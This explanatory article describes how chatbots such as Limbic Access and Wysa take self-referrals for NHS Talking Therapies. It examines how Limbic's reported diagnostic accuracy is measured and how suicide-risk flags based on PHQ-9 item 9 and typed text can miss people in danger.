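# Chatbot intake and triage in mental health services, and how clinicians review it

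## How people refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies and what the chatbot adds

NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression is a free National Health Service programme that offers psychological therapy to adults in England. It began in 2008 and was called Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) until 2023. Local services run it, and people can refer themselves without seeing a doctor first. Since the early 2020s, many of these services have used a chatbot on their websites to take these referrals. The chatbot asks about symptoms, scores a few standard questionnaires, flags answers that may indicate danger, and sends a report to the clinician who will assess the person.

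Services received 1.81 million referrals in the year to March 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026). That year, 1.17 million referrals "accessed" a service and 674,683 finished a course of treatment. These figures count referrals, so a person who applies twice is counted twice. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual* (2018; version 7, March 2024) reports that services saw 1.24 million people in 2022–23, of whom just over 664,000 went on to a course of treatment.

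In 2025–26, about 640,000 more referrals came in than reached a session that counts as access. This difference is only a rough guide, because the totals do not follow one group of referrals through the year. NHS England counts access only where at least one session included some treatment, so the gap probably includes people who were assessed and then went elsewhere, people who withdrew, people the service turned away and people still waiting. Some of them may have given the service no information beyond their answers at referral.

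### From first contact to treatment

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to use, published guidance on intake software for these services in July 2025. The guidance's *Committee discussion* chapter follows the manual in dividing the pathway into five steps: presentation, referral, the start of the pathway, assessment and next steps.

Presentation is the point at which somebody looks for help, or a GP or other professional suggests it. The NHS page *Talking therapies* (2025) invites people to refer themselves, without a diagnosis, for low mood, worry, phobias, panic, obsessive compulsive disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and several other problems. They must be registered with a GP and aged 18 or over, or 16 or over in some areas. People with psychosis, bipolar disorder or an eating disorder usually need a GP to refer them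 for therapy. NHS England's *NHS talking therapies completely changed my life* (February 2026) announced a campaign urging people with six common anxiety conditions to refer themselves online.

A referral is a formal request that can come from the person, a GP, a hospital or specialist mental health team, or a community organisation. It may arrive as a phone call, letter, email, paper form, web form or finished chatbot conversation. Its contents vary a good deal between services.

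Next the service checks risk and eligibility. Eligibility depends mostly on age and GP location. If something in the referral raises a safety concern, a healthcare professional contacts the person, finds out more and directs them to the right help. In some services an administrator or clinician checks eligibility before the first appointment, and in others the check happens at the appointment. NICE reports that when a service decides it is unsuitable for someone, it sends them a letter explaining the rejection and they don't get a clinical assessment. NICE's clinical experts pointed out that this conflicts with the manual, which says every patient should have an assessment with a clinician.

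People then wait for a first session. The national standard is that, among referrals that go on to a course of treatment, 75% should have a first session within six weeks and 95% within 18 weeks. In 2025–26, 89.1% of these referrals met the six-week mark. Because an answer about suicidal thoughts could otherwise go unread for weeks, NHS England tells services that collect questionnaires remotely to have a system for spotting and acting on any risk in them, even if the person never attends.

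The clinical assessment is the first one-to-one appointment. A trained clinician asks about the patient's main problem and its history, alcohol and drug use, money, housing, relationships and domestic violence, and agrees treatment goals with them. The clinician also assesses risk and is supposed to write a safety plan with every patient, whatever the apparent danger. The clinician then records a problem descriptor, which is a diagnostic code for the main problem they agree to work on, such as panic disorder.

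A wrong code can mean the wrong treatment. Somebody with PTSD or social anxiety disorder should go straight to a specialised high-intensity therapy, whereas somebody with milder depression will usually start with guided self-help. Clinicians are fairly good at noticing depression but often miss the anxiety disorder beneath it. In a 2014 national survey cited in the manual, fewer than a quarter of people with an anxiety disorder had ever had a professional recognise it.

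Psychological wellbeing practitioners (PWPs) conduct many of these first appointments. They complete a training programme accredited by the British Psychological Society, register with a professional body, and then have a year of structured support in their first job. They deliver the low-intensity treatments, mainly guided self-help drawing on cognitive behavioural therapy, under weekly supervision. NHS England suggests that PWPs make up about 35% of the clinical workforce and spend 18 to 20 hours a week with patients. Services have trouble keeping them because many move on to train as high-intensity therapists very soon after qualifying. NHS England now withholds funding for that training until two years after the PWP qualification. The person who receives a chatbot's report may therefore well be quite new to the work.

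Treatment follows stepped care, in which most people start with the least intrusive therapy likely to help and move to a more intensive one if it fails. The average course in 2025–26 was 8.6 sessions. Past or present suicidal thoughts do not by themselves exclude anyone, but a person with a clear plan or intent to act needs a more specialist service.

### The questionnaires and how to read them

Everyone in treatment fills in three short questionnaires at every session, and the chatbots give the same three at referral. The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) measures depression, the GAD-7 (Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale) measures anxiety, and the WSAS (Work and Social Adjustment Scale) measures how much the problem interferes with work, home, leisure, social life and family.

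| Questionnaire | Questions | Score range | NHS cut-off for a clinical case | Customary severity bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | 9 | 0–27 | 10 or more | 5 mild, 10 moderate, 15 moderately severe, 20 severe |
| GAD-7 | 7 | 0–21 | 8 or more | 5 mild, 10 moderate, 15 severe |
| WSAS | 5 | 0–40 | none | 10–20 significant impairment, above 20 moderately severe or worse |

The programme counts people as recovered if they scored above the cut-off for depression or anxiety at the start and below both cut-offs at the end. A high score does not show which disorder a person has. Most people who come to the service score high on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7, including many whose main problem is panic or trauma. Some people disabled by social anxiety score below the GAD-7 cut-off because they avoid what frightens them. NHS England therefore also asks for an anxiety disorder specific measure (ADSM), a questionnaire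 for one disorder, when such a disorder is the main problem.

Item 9 of the PHQ-9 concerns suicide and self-harm. Respondents report how often in the past two weeks they have had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves, choosing "not at all" (0), "several days" (1), "more than half the days" (2) or "nearly every day" (3). The item combines two different thoughts and covers only how often they occur, not plans, means or intent. It adds at most 3 points to the total, so a person can have such thoughts nearly every day and still score below the cut-off for depression.

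Studies of how well a question like this identifies people at risk repeatedly use four terms. *Sensitivity* is the share of people at risk whom a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of people not at risk whom it leaves unflagged. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who are at risk, and the *negative predictive value* is the share of unflagged people who are not.

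Sensitivity and specificity describe how the test performs on people who are in danger and people who are not, but the predictive values also depend on how common the danger is. If few people are in danger, a large proportion of even a decent test's alarms will be false. Its negative predictive value will be high almost regardless of the test's quality, because nearly everyone it doesn't flag was safe anyway. Sensitivity shows what share of the people in danger the test misses, but it is the hardest figure to obtain because someone has to find out whether the people the test didn't flag were in danger.

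NHS England calls risk questions used alone very poor predictors. Its manual reports that four out of five people who died by suicide while in contact with mental health services had been rated "low risk" at their last contact. Those ratings came from mental health services generally, not from item 9 or a chatbot, but their sensitivity was very low. The manual therefore tells clinicians to stop sorting people into low, medium and high risk, and not to base decisions about care on standard risk questions alone.

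### What a digital front door adds

A phone call lets staff hear hesitation and ask follow-up questions, but only in working hours, and someone must then type up the answers. A GP's letter contains only what the GP chose to include. An ordinary web form can be filled in at any time but asks everyone the same questions, and in some services staff still copy the answers into the patient record by hand. NICE found that the information available before an assessment is often poor, so clinicians spend part of the appointment collecting it. Its clinical experts added that less experienced staff often gather too little information, which leads to wrong diagnoses. The guidance gives no measurements to support this opinion, but it is the main clinical argument for the software.

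The manual and NICE's guidance use the term "digital front door" for software that collects referral and screening information before the clinical assessment. (Ministers also use it for an unrelated plan to offer mental health care through the NHS App.) The software takes referrals at any hour, scores questionnaires as people complete them, can immediately direct ineligible people elsewhere, and can write the results straight into the electronic record. Some products also use artificial intelligence to choose further questions or suggest what the problem might be. This use of AI distinguishes a chatbot from a well-made form, but people who dislike talking to strangers may value it less than not having to make a call. People can still use the phone or go through their GP, and NICE's committee relied on this when it judged that those who struggle with the technology were unlikely to lose out.

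### The products and their reach

Limbic Access, a chatbot made by the company Limbic, is one of two products that matter for the evidence. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, an article by Limbic's own team, describes it as popping up when somebody visits a service's website. The chatbot collects contact details, eligibility, symptoms and the three questionnaire scores. According to NICE's *Information about the technologies*, its report to the clinician summarises the person's concerns, risk levels and scores on disorder-specific measures, and includes predictions of the diagnosis. Limbic charges between £4.20 and £6.59 per referral, with lower prices at higher volumes.

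The Wysa Digital Referral Assistant does a similar job but is registered as a lower class of medical device. It starts with demographic questions and moves on to the clinical questionnaires only if the referral goes ahead. Each service sets its own criteria for flagging people for review, so the same answers could in principle be flagged by one service but not another. The assistant also offers mindfulness exercises while people answer the questions. Wysa charges £10,180 to set up a service in the first year and then £1.39 to £3.90 for each referral.

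A third product, Psyomics's Censeo, hardly appears in the NHS Talking Therapies evidence. NICE removed Censeo Digital from the description of technologies in *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) in July 2025, the month the guidance was published, according to the update notes, which include no reason for the removal.

The published percentages give only a rough idea of how many NHS Talking Therapies services use chatbots. In July 2025 NICE said that about 40% of services used Limbic Access, without giving a source for the figure, and that "several" used Wysa. Limbic claims on an undated web page that it "has served 45%" of NHS Talking Therapies and has delivered clinical assessments for more than 500,000 patients. "Has served" may include services that have since stopped using it, and "clinical assessments" here can only mean the chatbot's intake, since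 the manual uses the term for assessments carried out by a clinician. A Limbic press release from August 2026 gives a larger figure of 820,000 patients, but that covers the United States as well as Britain. *Mental Health Services*, a written answer to Parliament in February by the health minister Zubir Ahmed (2026), reported "rapid adoption" of these tools but gave no number.

All the percentages are shares of services. They don't measure the share of referrals that come through a chatbot, because a service that has bought one still takes referrals by phone and GP letter.

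### The rule that a clinician decides

NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression manual* encourages services to consider digital front doors, on the condition that nobody allocates a problem descriptor until a full, clinician-led assessment has taken place. The condition dates from the March 2024 edition, which the manual's web page still listed as the latest update at the end of August 2026. NICE repeated the rule in 2025 and accordingly excluded Limbic Access's ability to suggest problem descriptors from its assessment, because that function goes beyond what a digital front door is for.

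Services keep the function on despite the rule, which does not obviously require them to switch it off. The rule governs what goes into the record and when. A PWP can read a suggested problem before the appointment, ask a few questions that confirm it, enter the same code afterwards and still comply fully. Some of the clinical and patient experts who advised NICE had a similar worry, that the software might select what the clinician sees and so steer the diagnosis. The companies reply that their products inform a clinician who remains in charge.

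The strength of that reply depends on whether clinicians re-examine the chatbot's assessment of a person's risk and main problem or mostly accept it. It also depends on whether anyone has measured missed risk, meaning cases where the intake process did not flag a person in danger, or where nobody acted on the flag in time.

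## How the chatbot questions people and predicts their main problem

Limbic told the external assessment group (EAG), the University of Liverpool team that reviewed the evidence for NICE, that most people finish a Limbic Access referral in about nine minutes, or about 11 if they have a physical disability. By the end, the software has usually estimated the person's main problem. The EAG's report, included in NICE's *Assessment report overview of digital front door technologies* (2025), is the most detailed public account of how these chatbots work, but its product descriptions come almost entirely from the companies.

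### The Limbic Access conversation

Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues (2023), in *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, describe the order in which the chatbot asked its questions in nine services in 2021 and 2022. Some of these researchers developed the chatbot and sell it. The chatbot first asks for age and location, because each service only takes people from its own area and age range. It immediately tells anyone who doesn't qualify and directs them elsewhere. Everyone else then gives contact and demographic details.

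At this point the chatbot has the minimum it needs to send a referral, and it asks whether the person would like to add something about their mental health. If they say no, it sends the referral without the clinical part. Of 21,546 people, 20,860 (97%) filled in the whole clinical part. Limbic later gave NICE's assessors a lower figure for four services, 12,832 complete referrals out of 15,371 (83%). The company seems to have counted referrals as complete only if they included extra anxiety questionnaires that the early version lacked, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean people became less willing to answer.

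People who continue describe their difficulties in their own words, then complete the PHQ-9, GAD-7, WSAS and some screening questions using buttons and tick boxes. According to the EAG's report for NICE, the chatbot also asks about phobias, alcohol and drug use, medication, employment and long-term illnesses, and it searches the typed account for words that may point to danger. Limbic's timestamps show that people spend an average of 3.9 minutes on the demographic questions and 4.6 minutes on the standard questionnaires. When 32 former patients tried the chatbot, 12 thought the list of questions was long and eight said the clinical questions were emotionally difficult.

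The early version asked a pre-set list of questions. Limbic told NICE that the software contained no machine learning until it became a Class IIa medical device in January 2023. Rollwage and colleagues call the product an AI tool throughout their paper, but Limbic's statement implies that at the time of the study it was closer to a questionnaire delivered as a chat. Their results can't support claims about the prediction model, because Limbic added it afterwards.

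### How the model chooses the extra questions

The Class IIa version also asks the standard questions, then uses the answers to decide what to ask next. NHS England wants an anxiety disorder specific measure (ADSM) for anyone whose main problem is a specific anxiety disorder, but at referral nobody knows yet what a person's main problem is. Giving everyone every ADSM would lengthen a conversation that some people already find too long. Limbic instead uses a machine learning model trained on data from past patients to learn which patterns of answers tend to go with which diagnosis.

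The model uses what the person has entered so far, including demographic details and the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 answers, to estimate the probability of each diagnostic category. Limbic's *Improving the Quality of Clinical Assessments in Talking Therapies Through Machine Learning* (2024), a white paper that pools three studies, covers eight categories. The software then gives the person the ADSMs for the two most probable categories.

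Suppose somebody scores 13 on the PHQ-9 and 16 on the GAD-7. Those totals would fit generalised anxiety, panic disorder, PTSD or social anxiety. If the model puts panic disorder at 45%, generalised anxiety at 30% and splits the remaining 25% among the other six, the person gets a panic questionnaire and a worry questionnaire. They get nothing further about trauma or social situations. (These are imaginary percentages, but the procedure is the one the EAG describes.)

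The software then adds potential diagnoses to the referral, with the reason for each, such as a score above a threshold on a particular ADSM. It marks the questionnaires it left out as "not administered", which means the model rated those disorders less likely than two others. The person may never have had the chance to mention them.

The published lists of conditions differ slightly. The white paper has eight categories, but Limbic told NICE's assessors that the model covers nine conditions. The EAG's description of the output also lists nine: depression, generalised anxiety, panic disorder, PTSD, obsessive compulsive disorder (OCD), eating disorders, health anxiety, specific phobia and social phobia. The white paper may leave out eating disorders, since these services don't usually treat them, but that is a guess. The model can't suggest a problem that isn't on its list.

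Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues (2026), a team at Limbic, describe the procedure a little differently in *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*. They say the software gives the extra questionnaires when it needs to resolve uncertainty about the most likely problems, so a person whose first answers point clearly to one problem might get none. The report to the clinician names a primary and a secondary problem.

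There is some evidence that the extra questions help. Limbic is running a randomised trial of its software with and without the model, and gave NICE's assessors a preliminary result from 5,030 people. Clinicians detected specific anxiety disorders significantly more often when the software had chosen ADSMs at referral (p<0.01). The EAG doesn't report an effect size. The increase is probably good, since clinicians often miss these disorders, but it could also happen if the suggestions led clinicians to record disorders that people didn't have.

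### What 93% accuracy measures

Carrington (2023) announced on Limbic's behalf, in *AI mental health chatbot that predicts disorders becomes first in world*, that the tool could predict mental health disorders with 93% accuracy. *New AI tools help clinicians screen for mental health conditions* (KFF Health News, 2023) attributed the same figure, for the eight most common disorders, to Limbic's co-founder Ross Harper. Limbic's sales page now gives "92% diagnostic reliability" instead.

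Limbic's white paper and submissions contain several tests of the model, which the EAG collected for NICE.

| Test | Cases | Score |
|---|---|---|
| White paper, historical data | 18,278 | 93.5% |
| White paper, prospective data | 2,557 | 94.2% |
| White paper, live data from after the Class IIa launch | 890 | 92.47% |
| Cross-validation for the Class IIa audit | 46,413 | 92.5% |
| Newly collected patients for the Class IIa audit | 773 | 93.7% |

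In cross-validation, the developers split the data into ten parts, train the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested it on every part. This stops the model from scoring well by memorising its test cases, but all the cases still come from the same pool of data. The live test is closer to real use. Its score is equivalent to 823 correct predictions for 890 people, and with that many cases the true figure could plausibly be from about 91% to 94%. The scores in the table are close enough that none looks like a fluke.

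In the three white-paper studies, Limbic counted a prediction as correct if the person's diagnosis was either of the model's top two. For example, if the model ranked depression first and panic disorder second, the prediction counted as correct whichever of them the clinician recorded. Most readers would take "93% accuracy" to mean the score for the first choice alone, which the EAG does not report.

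The top-two rule is reasonable for choosing questionnaires, because the software asks the ADSMs for both of the top two problems and only needs the right one to be among them. The 93% figure therefore measures how well the software picks questionnaires. Limbic calculated it from the ranking before the person answered the extra questions, whereas the potential diagnoses that reach the clinician also draw on those answers. These diagnoses might well be more accurate than the ranking, but the 93% figure doesn't cover them.

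The 93% figure is also hard to judge without a baseline. Picking two of the eight problems at random would succeed a quarter of the time. But depression and generalised anxiety are much more common in these services than, say, OCD, so a program that ignored the answers and always named those two would be right for whatever share of patients has one of them as their main problem. The EAG did not report the spread of diagnoses in any of the datasets, so that share can't be calculated from its report.

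A model can score well overall while often being wrong about less common problems. If, hypothetically, the two most common problems accounted for 60% of cases, always naming those two would score 60%, and a model that scored 93% would have to be right about at least 82% of the remaining cases. If they accounted for 80%, the model could score 93% while being right about only 65% of the rest. The rarer anxiety disorders are the main reason for asking extra questions, so a breakdown by diagnosis would be more useful than another overall score. Limbic did break its results down by age, gender, ethnicity and disability or health status, and the scores ranged only from 91.0% to 93.9%.

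On the live data, the model's top two predictions left out the right problem for 67 of 890 people. The EAG estimated for NICE that an average service might receive between about 4,800 and 7,400 chatbot referrals a year. If all of those people went on to an assessment, the same error rate would mean that the model ranked the main problem third or lower for about 360 to 560 of them. In the four services for which Limbic supplied figures, though, 63% of people who came through the chatbot attended an assessment. The rest have no diagnosis to check the model against, so no accuracy figure can include them.

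Limbic claims that, among 773 patients whose data were newly collected, its model's predictions agreed with the final diagnosis in 93.7% of cases, compared with 85.1% for clinicians' first assessments. Clinicians recorded the final diagnosis after treatment. Limbic told NICE's assessors that the model was significantly more reliable than clinicians at the first assessment.

This comparison probably gave the model two guesses and the clinicians one. Limbic quotes the 93.7% as the top of a range that includes its other scores, which suggests that it used the same top-two rule here, although the EAG doesn't confirm this. A fair test would compare the model's first choice with the clinician's diagnosis, or let the clinicians name a second possibility. However, the clinicians' score is probably too high, because a therapist has no reason to change an inherited diagnosis code unless something looks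 wrong, so the first diagnosis is likely to have influenced the final one. The sample also excludes everyone who dropped out before the end of treatment.

The Class IIa version was in use when the live data were collected, so the clinicians who made the diagnoses could see the model's suggestions and the scores on the questionnaires it had picked. Some of the agreement may come from clinicians following the software's suggestions, although Limbic's own test with 40 clinicians found no significant harm from wrong questionnaires.

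These figures have had fairly little outside scrutiny. Limbic says a UK Approved Body, which can certify medical devices, verified its accuracy claim. The EAG judged the ADSM results to be outside the scope NICE had set and reported them for information only. It did not carry out a full critical appraisal of any study. The two peer-reviewed papers in its review both concern the version without the model. Limbic also lists a peer-reviewed conference paper on the model, *Real-world evaluation of a machine learning decision-support system for mental health assessments* (2023), which the EAG's review did not include.

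### Errors the model learns from clinicians

Limbic's tests measure how often the model agrees with clinicians, because the nearest thing to a right answer in routine NHS data is the problem descriptor that a clinician entered in the record. Agreement is a poor measure of accuracy if those clinicians are often wrong.

Suppose clinicians record 30 of 100 people with PTSD as depressed because nobody asked about trauma. The training data then contain 30 people who answer like someone with PTSD but are labeled "depression", and the model learns to predict depression for people like them. When Limbic tests the model on new patients assessed by the same clinicians, repeating their mistake raises its score, and correctly predicting PTSD can lower it. The top-two rule reduces this problem because the model can list both conditions, but predictions that repeat systematic errors in the labels still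 count as correct.

Random errors by individual clinicians are less of a worry because they tend to cancel out over thousands of cases. This is how a model could match final diagnoses more often than individual clinicians do at a first appointment, even though it has learned nothing that clinicians as a group don't know. Errors that most clinicians share, such as overlooking an anxiety disorder in somebody who is obviously depressed, don't cancel out.

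Using the diagnosis from the end of treatment helps, because by then a therapist has had weeks to notice if the first diagnosis was wrong. Limbic calls this final diagnosis the "ground truth" for its 773 patients. The EAG did not report whether the larger datasets used the first diagnosis or the final one.

The ADSMs partly avoid this problem because their scores depend on the person's own answers, not on clinicians' labels. Someone with PTSD who gets the trauma questionnaire will probably score high on it, whatever diagnoses clinicians have given similar people. But the model decides who gets which questionnaire. If clinicians habitually overlook a disorder, the model will tend to rank it low, and people who have it will tend not to get the questionnaire that would have detected it.

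*AI and mental health* (2025), a journal article on models that learn from diagnostic classifications, criticises their reliance on the American *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*. The manual's categories group together quite different patients and have little predictive value, so a model could reproduce them perfectly and still provide little useful information. The same objection applies to the *International Classification of Diseases*, the manual whose codes the NHS uses. It has less force in NHS Talking Therapies, where the category largely decides which treatment a person gets, so predicting it matters even if the category is crude.

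### Wysa's rules

The Wysa Digital Referral Assistant doesn't predict a diagnosis, so it doesn't learn from clinicians' labels. It asks its clinical questions only after the referral is accepted. Acceptance seems to be automatic because, according to the EAG's report for NICE, services accept everyone who meets the age and GP conditions. The person then answers the standard questionnaires and provides the other data that services must collect. In two services for which Wysa supplied figures, 85% and 90% of people finished this part.

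Each service can change the wording and order of Wysa's questions and the flags that go into the patient record. The software uses language processing to look for signs of self-harm or domestic violence in typed answers. Otherwise it collects answers and applies the service's rules to them. A healthcare professional reviews every referral.

A service manager can read a Wysa rule, see why it flagged somebody and change it the same week, whereas nobody can check Limbic's ranking in that way. But a rule's quality depends on the people who wrote it, and 28 services have their own settings. They are in effect running slightly different products, so a test in one is weak evidence about the others. Limbic's model does have a score that others can dispute. Limbic Access is customisable too, though, and the EAG found it unclear whether, or how, services had customised any of the products in the studies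 it reviewed.

The EAG also noted that the two companies define accuracy differently and that no universally accepted definition exists. For Limbic, accuracy mostly means the model's agreement with clinicians, though the company also pointed NICE's assessors to a fall in the number of people who later moved to a more or less intensive treatment. Wysa's main evidence on quality and accuracy came from one service, which booked 91% of people who had answered all the clinical questions into 30-minute assessments instead of the usual 60. The shorter bookings show how much the service trusted the information, but not whether it was right. Wysa also said that its software gave clinicians a wider range of information in over 65% of appointments in one case study, but couldn't tell the EAG how many referrals the study covered or how the extra information affected the assessments. It has since planned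 a study with the Whittington NHS trust to test whether its data help practitioners choose the right treatment.

### Large language models

Neither company appears to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, carrying out NHS intake. The closest sign of one is a reference in the paper by Mircea and colleagues. They write that Limbic Access reached a diagnostic accuracy "that surpassed human assessment in past studies", and cite *The Limbic Layer*, a 2024 paper by Limbic staff that, judging by its title, is about adapting large language models for clinical use.

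This is weak evidence that the intake chatbot has changed. Mircea and colleagues describe a tool that infers the likeliest problems with "proprietary machine learning algorithms", which could equally describe the older model. They surveyed how clinicians felt about their assessments, and they list the lack of an objective measure of accuracy among the study's limitations. Limbic does use generative AI in a separate product, Limbic Care, which supports patients during treatment. The EAG left that product out of its review for NICE because it isn't a digital front door.

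If either company moved its intake to a large language model, neither the 93% figure nor the trial result on anxiety disorders would still describe the product. The EAG has already faced a milder form of this problem, because both peer-reviewed studies of Limbic Access cover a version that services no longer use. It recommended continuous data collection to check whether later versions perform as well as earlier ones.

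## How the chatbot flags suicide risk, and how a flag can fail

At the assessment, a clinician can correct a wrong guess about someone's main problem, but a person close to suicide may not be safe until then. Limbic Access and Wysa therefore both check people's referral answers for signs of danger, and add a risk flag to the referral if they find any.

### What triggers a flag and what happens next

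The most obvious trigger for a flag is item 9 of the PHQ-9. Everyone who finishes the questionnaires answers it, so a service can flag every answer above a chosen level. But item 9 doesn't cover plans or intent. Mircea and colleagues give suicidal intent as their example of an acute risk that triggers an alert in Limbic Access, so the chatbot presumably asks about intent in a separate question or infers it from what people type.

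The software can also flag someone based on a search of their typed answers or, in Wysa, on criteria the service has set. Wysa also looks for domestic violence, so some of its flags concern a threat from somebody else. NICE's descriptions of the two products don't include the item 9 answer that triggers a flag in either one, although that threshold has a large effect on how many people the products miss.

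If the answers suggest acute danger, Limbic Access immediately directs the person to emergency services and sends the service a "crisis alert". It also puts a risk level in the referral report. These measures work only if the person acts on the advice, a member of staff sees the alert, and the clinician reads the report, perhaps weeks later.

According to NICE's *Supporting documents for consultation* (2025), Wysa writes its flags into the patient record only "where data fields exist". If a service's record system has no field for a flag, staff will need another way to find it.

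### Nights and weekends

Limbic advertises a "24/7 referral path", so some people will report suicidal thoughts to the chatbot in the middle of the night. The advice to contact emergency services appears at any hour because it doesn't need staff, but the person may be unable to act on it. According to NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, the 2025 guidance for mental health practitioners, fear of hospital admission often stops people from telling anyone that they feel suicidal. The same fear could stop them from calling an ambulance.

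The crisis alert reaches the service at once, but if staff work only office hours, nobody will read it until they return. Somebody who finishes a referral at 11pm on a Friday would wait 58 hours, until 9am on Monday, for someone to read the alert, or 82 hours if Monday is a bank holiday. NICE's product descriptions include no deadline for reading a flag and no arrangement for nights or weekends. The NHS Talking Therapies manual requires services to have a system for acting on risk in remote questionnaires, but a service could arguably meet that requirement by checking its alerts every morning. Having an on-call clinician or the local crisis team receive the alerts would protect people much better but cost more.

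People who believe a clinician has already seen their answers may wait for a call instead of ringing a helpline, so the chatbot should tell them when someone will read their answers.

### How people in danger slip through

Some people never reach the risk questions because they skip the clinical part or give up before the end. Some may give up because the questions upset them. Referrals for people who never reach the risk questions contain no flag, which a busy reader could take to mean that nothing is wrong.

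Others answer the question untruthfully. NHS England warns that people may deny suicidal thoughts out of shame or fear, and tells practitioners not to take a denial at face value. A practitioner can notice a change in tone, return to the subject later, or try again at the next appointment, once the person trusts them more. The chatbot has only one sitting and can't hear the person's tone of voice. Some people may find it easier to admit suicidal thoughts to a chatbot than to a stranger on the phone. If so, the chatbot would miss fewer people through false denials than a phone call does.

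A high threshold misses people who do disclose. A service with too many flags to handle might flag only people who report the thoughts on "more than half the days". Somebody who chose "several days" wouldn't get a flag from item 9, even if they had made a plan on one of those days. A separate question about plans would solve this if the chatbot asked everyone, not just those who score high on item 9.

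Free text is harder to interpret than a tick box. A program that searches for particular words will flag "I would never kill myself" and miss "I just want everything to stop". NHS England's example of an ambiguous remark is "there's not much point any longer", which contains no word that a simple keyword list would include. NHS England also notes in its guidance that people in great distress tend to be less coherent, so the software may do worst on the most important messages.

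People writing in a second language probably face a higher risk of this. They may translate an idiom literally, misspell a key word, or keep the account short because writing takes effort. They may also misread item 9. NICE recognises that people who can't read English may need extra support and that some would benefit from versions in other languages. That advice is about access to the software and doesn't cover how well the software detects danger in what people write.

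Danger can also arise after the person has sent the form. NHS Innovation Accelerator, a programme that promotes new products in the NHS, puts the average wait for a clinical assessment at 22 days. According to NHS England's guidance, suicidal impulses can change within minutes, and many people who act on them had no plan to do so shortly beforehand. An answer that was correct when the person gave it may be wrong days later, and a questionnaire filled in once can't detect the change. The service has to ask again during the wait, or make it easy for people to report that things have got worse.

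Finally, the software may correctly flag a person at risk, but staff may not read the alert in time. The alert may arrive at night or go to a shared inbox that each person assumes somebody else is watching, or staff may have become used to false alarms. A test of the software's accuracy wouldn't reveal this kind of failure.

### How well item 9 predicts suicide attempts

The largest study here is Simon and colleagues' *Risk of Suicide Attempt and Suicide Death* (2016). They searched medical records, insurance claims and death certificates for later suicide attempts and deaths among 509,945 adult outpatients in four American health systems, who had completed 1,228,308 PHQ questionnaires. They found 9,203 people with a non-fatal attempt and 484 who died by suicide.

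Over the two years after a questionnaire, the risk of a suicide attempt was about 0.5% for people who had answered "not at all" to item 9 and about 3.5% for those who had answered "nearly every day". The risk of death by suicide was 0.04% and 0.19% respectively. Item 9's association with both outcomes barely weakened when the researchers adjusted for people's depression scores on the other eight questions, so it is a strong predictor that provides information the rest of the PHQ-9 doesn't.

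Item 9 still misses a large share of the people who go on to harm themselves. The researchers counted 1,145 suicide attempts, fatal and non-fatal, within 30 days of a questionnaire, and 447 (39%) followed an answer of "not at all". So did 28 of the 78 deaths (36%). If a service flagged every answer other than "not at all", sensitivity would be 61% for attempts and 64% for deaths. If it flagged only "more than half the days" and "nearly every day", sensitivity would fall to about 35%.

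A strong predictor can miss this many people because most patients answer "not at all". Each of them is at low risk, but there are so many that together they account for over a third of the attempts.

The study's results can't be applied directly to a chatbot in England. These patients answered during visits to doctors and therapists, and 58% of the questionnaires came from people who had received a mental health diagnosis or treatment in the previous 90 days. Many people who refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies are asking for help for the first time, at home, through a website. They might be more open about suicidal thoughts than the study's patients, or less open.

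In most cases, the American clinicians also saw the answers and may have acted on them. If they prevented some attempts among people who disclosed suicidal thoughts, the true link between item 9 and later attempts is stronger than the study found, and the 39% overstates how much the question misses. But the researchers counted only attempts that led to medical treatment, and did not report how people who attempted suicide but never sought treatment had answered.

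Item 9 is particularly poor at identifying who is in danger this week. Even among people who answered "nearly every day", only about one in 500 attempted suicide within seven days and about one in 10,000 died. Simon and colleagues concluded that short-term prediction isn't feasible and that clinicians should treat these thoughts as a sign of lasting vulnerability. People who had them nearly every day were about 10 times as likely to attempt suicide soon afterwards as those who answered "not at all", and still about four times as likely 18 months later. A chatbot that uses item 9 mainly to trigger an emergency message is therefore relying on it for short-term prediction, its weakest use. A clinician who sees the answer three weeks later should take it just as seriously, even if the person now feels better.

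The results for young people are worse, which matters because some services accept referrals from the age of 16. In *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, a study of a version of the questionnaire for teenagers, 67.9% of the adolescents who attempted suicide within a year had not reported any thoughts of death or self-harm on item 9. Two further questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour missed 78.0% and 71.2% of them. An extra question can still help if it identifies people the others miss, but these figures suggest that adding a few more won't solve the problem.

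### Software that reads what people write

A language model could improve on a list of words because it can recognise that "I would never" reverses the meaning of what follows, or that "everything to stop" may refer to life. Limbic lists a 2023 conference paper, *Improving Crisis Detection in Mental Health Patients with NLP Machine Learning Models*, among its research. NLP, or natural language processing, is the analysis of ordinary text by computer.

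A sensitivity figure for a model like this is only informative if the test resembles intake. The texts should come from people referring themselves, because forum posts and cases invented by researchers are usually longer and more explicit than what people type into a box on an NHS website. The test must also establish who was really in danger. If it only measures whether the model agrees with clinicians' ratings of the texts, the result has the same weakness as Limbic's 93% for diagnosis. A model that reads text cannot detect risk in someone who writes nothing about suicide or leaves the box blank.

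The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many of the texts come from people in danger. Suppose a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and researchers test it on 1,000 texts, half of them from people in danger. It flags 450 of those 500 texts and 50 of the others, so nine in ten flags are correct. If only 2% of the texts came from people in danger, about one flag in six would be correct.

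### What moving the threshold does

To illustrate the effect of the threshold, suppose 10,000 people refer themselves through a chatbot, somewhat more than the EAG expected an average service to receive that way in a year, and 200 of them (2%) are in acute danger. The flag has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

The chatbot flags 160 of the 200 people in danger and 980 of the 9,800 people who are not. Staff therefore receive 1,140 flags, of which about one in seven is a true case. Of the 8,860 people without a flag, 40 are in danger and the rest, more than 99.5%, are safe.

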